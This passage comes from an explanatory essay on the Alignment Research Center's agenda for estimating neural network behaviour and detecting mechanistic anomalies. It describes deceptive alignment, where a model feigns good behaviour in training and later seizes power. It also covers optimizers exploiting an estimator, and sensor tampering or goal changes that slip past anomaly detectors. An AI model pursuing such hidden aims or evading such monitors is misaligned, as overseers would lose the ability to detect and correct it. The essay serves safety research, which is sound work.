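In 2026 the Alignment Research Center also launched a contest for better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest, notes that the published methods break down as networks get deeper. One contestant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes an entry for networks of width 1,024 and depth 16. The entry combines a form of covariance propagation, weighted at 75%, with a refined form of sampling, weighted at 25%. The mixture beat both components because their errors partly cancelled, and the report puts the improvement over its baseline at about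 25%. So for deep networks, samples still supply information that covariances miss.

### From random weights to trained ones

Training changes a network's weights to make it better at a task, so interactions that are typically small when the weights are random may no longer be small. The May 2026 paper tested this indirectly by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the weights to reduce the paper's estimate of the error instead of an error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The paper suggests that one reason may be that its guarantees apply only to random networks, not to partly trained ones.

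*Competing with sampling* describes work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants in a trained network need not be the low-order ones. Its researchers instead expand the network's value before the final activation function as a polynomial. They supply the polynomial's coefficients as advice, and believe an algorithm can learn these coefficients while the network trains. The cumulants of the polynomial are infinite sums built from the coefficients. When the post appeared, the researchers could add up these sums if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but were still working on more moderate sizes.

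They hope to extend this approach to every kind of network. Under their matching sampling principle, every network should have an explanation that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling, and that is no longer than a constant multiple of the network's description. An explanation could satisfy a simple version of the principle just by containing the answer. To prevent this, the full version splits the input into a context and a random part, and requires accurate averages for randomly chosen contexts.

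The post illustrates the principle with a circuit that takes 100 input bits. Assuming independence gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible cause is that different gates share inputs, and an explanation could include the resulting correlations. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, there is no further reason to find. The explanation only has to include the fact that the other bits don't matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases.

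A practical version of the principle also requires a way to find explanations. It proposes that every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm that tracks the training and takes at most a constant multiple of its running time. This would make it possible to train a network directly on estimates of its behaviour. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, says that good estimates for the most advanced models should reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. They could do so even if the model's behaviour looked harmless on every training input.

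Training against an estimate also makes unnoticed dependences more dangerous. An optimizer can lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe by making catastrophes rarer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore calls for an estimator that is robust against an adversary. The primes don't illustrate this problem, since nothing adjusts them to exploit the errors of Cramér's model.

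### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Heuristic explanations might also show when a network produces a normal output for an abnormal reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict pictures of the diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures can be identical in both cases.

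If the model's prediction takes the tampering into account, the model in some sense represents the tampering, even though its output doesn't show it. Getting this information out of the model is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" of the title. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed approach. The first step is to find an explanation for why the diamond appears in the predicted pictures across a set of trusted examples without tampering. The detector then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on each new input, and flags the input for investigation if it doesn't. A flag doesn't reveal the missing information, but it indicates that the output may be incomplete.

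An unnoticed dependence can cause false alarms. Suppose an explanation describes each of X and Y = X² − 1 accurately but treats them as independent. It predicts that X > 3 and Y > 8 will occur together on about one input in 270,000. They actually occur together on about one ordinary input in 740, so a detector that flags this combination as suspicious would flag normal inputs 370 times as often as expected.

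An explanation can also miss tampering if it includes a dependence but not its cause. In the trusted examples, the cameras agree because they all film the same diamond. An explanation that includes only this agreement would account for these examples. But if a thief sends the same false picture to every camera, the cameras still agree and the detector flags nothing. For the detector to catch this, the explanation has to include the diamond as the cause of the agreement.

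Researchers have tested simpler detectors that use a model's internal values but no formal explanation. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". The rule is sometimes right, so the answer alone does not always show which method the model used. The detector is trained only on trusted examples and has to flag when the model switches methods.

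In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models of this kind. Some detectors distinguished the two cases well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. We can learn little about heuristic explanations from these results, because the detectors measured how far internal values were from their usual range, not whether a stated reason still applied.

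Deceptive alignment poses a further difficulty because a deceptive model might behave well during training in order to gain power later, and then seize power for the same reason. A detector that flags only behavior that occurs for new reasons could miss the change, unless the explanation were specific enough to distinguish pretending from honest cooperation. In a comment on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Vaniver suggested that the important cases typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons. A detector can help with those cases only if it treats a change in the model's goals as an anomaly.

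*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining ordinary good performance. Its author adds that he could not begin to say how such a detector would work.

### Is the comparison with the primes a good one?

Several objections rest on differences between trained networks and primes. One is that training selects for structure. Cramér's model fails because of a few regularities in the primes that serve no purpose, whereas a network is useful because its parts interact. Independence may therefore be a poor default assumption for networks, with exceptions almost everywhere.

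The May 2026 paper suggests splitting the weights into a structured part, selected by training, and a random part, and assuming independence only for the random part. Number theorists treat primes similarly, with divisibility by small primes as the structured part. Nobody has yet shown how to separate the two parts in a realistic network. The success with random networks supports the treatment of the random part but doesn't test the separation, which is the harder half of the proposal.

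A second objection is that primes follow a known rule. Every correction for small divisors comes from the sieve of Eratosthenes, and number theorists can calculate the size of each in advance. For twin primes, correcting for the first six primes gives a total correction within 2% of its final value. Random networks have a comparable guarantee, since the error falls predictably as one tracks more cumulants, but trained networks have no such guarantee.

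One reply is that networks have known rules too. The weights specify every calculation, and the training program specifies how the weights arose. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, and the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives this example and suggests that a good explanation might be a series of programs that reproduce the system, each longer than the last but faster to run.

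This reply shows that a short description can exist, but that description may not be useful. The rule for generating primes fits in a sentence, yet nobody discovered what it implies for short intervals until 1985. Similarly, rerunning AlphaZero's training would reproduce its weights without identifying which neurons depend on each other.

A third objection is that a trained network may have no compact list of dependences. The Alignment Research Center expects explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible, which it accepts as long as an algorithm can use them. But even an explanation of that size has to leave out most possible interactions, because the number of cumulants grows much faster than the number of weights.

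An explanation has limited capacity, so some procedure has to decide which features of the network and its data to include. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* focuses on this problem. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year before becoming sceptical of its plans, argues that solving it is essential for explaining anything interesting, that it seems "extremely hard", and that nobody knows how to do it. Choosing the wrong features could leave out the one dependence that matters for a rare catastrophe, because that dependence contributes almost nothing to average performance.

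The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had identified a similar weakness itself. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides ARC's plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they apply to a particular case. It calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to think it is feasible. ARC also recommends Matolcsi's criticism to its readers.

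Cryptography strengthens the objection. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If the weights of a finished network were scrambled in this way, no practical analysis could find the hidden dependences. The organization therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. That would avoid the difficulty only if the structure is recognizable when it first forms, which has not been shown.

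Real inputs also don't follow a simple distribution, and no analysis of a network's weights can show how often people ask for help with homework. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the network without them. The paper's reason is that training may have selected the weights to mislead us, but the world's data hasn't been selected that way unless someone has tampered with it. For a simple family of normal distributions, one can estimate the mean from data and then calculate the network's average output. ARC has spent little time on realistic data.

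Matolcsi also questions whether the basic concepts are clear enough. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls explaining the research to outsiders, who asked what would happen if an AI built another robot to tamper with the cameras. He could answer that the explanation should also cover delegated actions, but he could not say what that meant, what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument was, or what it meant for one to explain a behaviour. He did not regard these questions as minor details, because they came up within minutes.

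The replies to these objections are mostly expectations about future work. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the agenda an "ambitious bet". Researchers can test it sooner on very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They think that understanding networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become quite easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.
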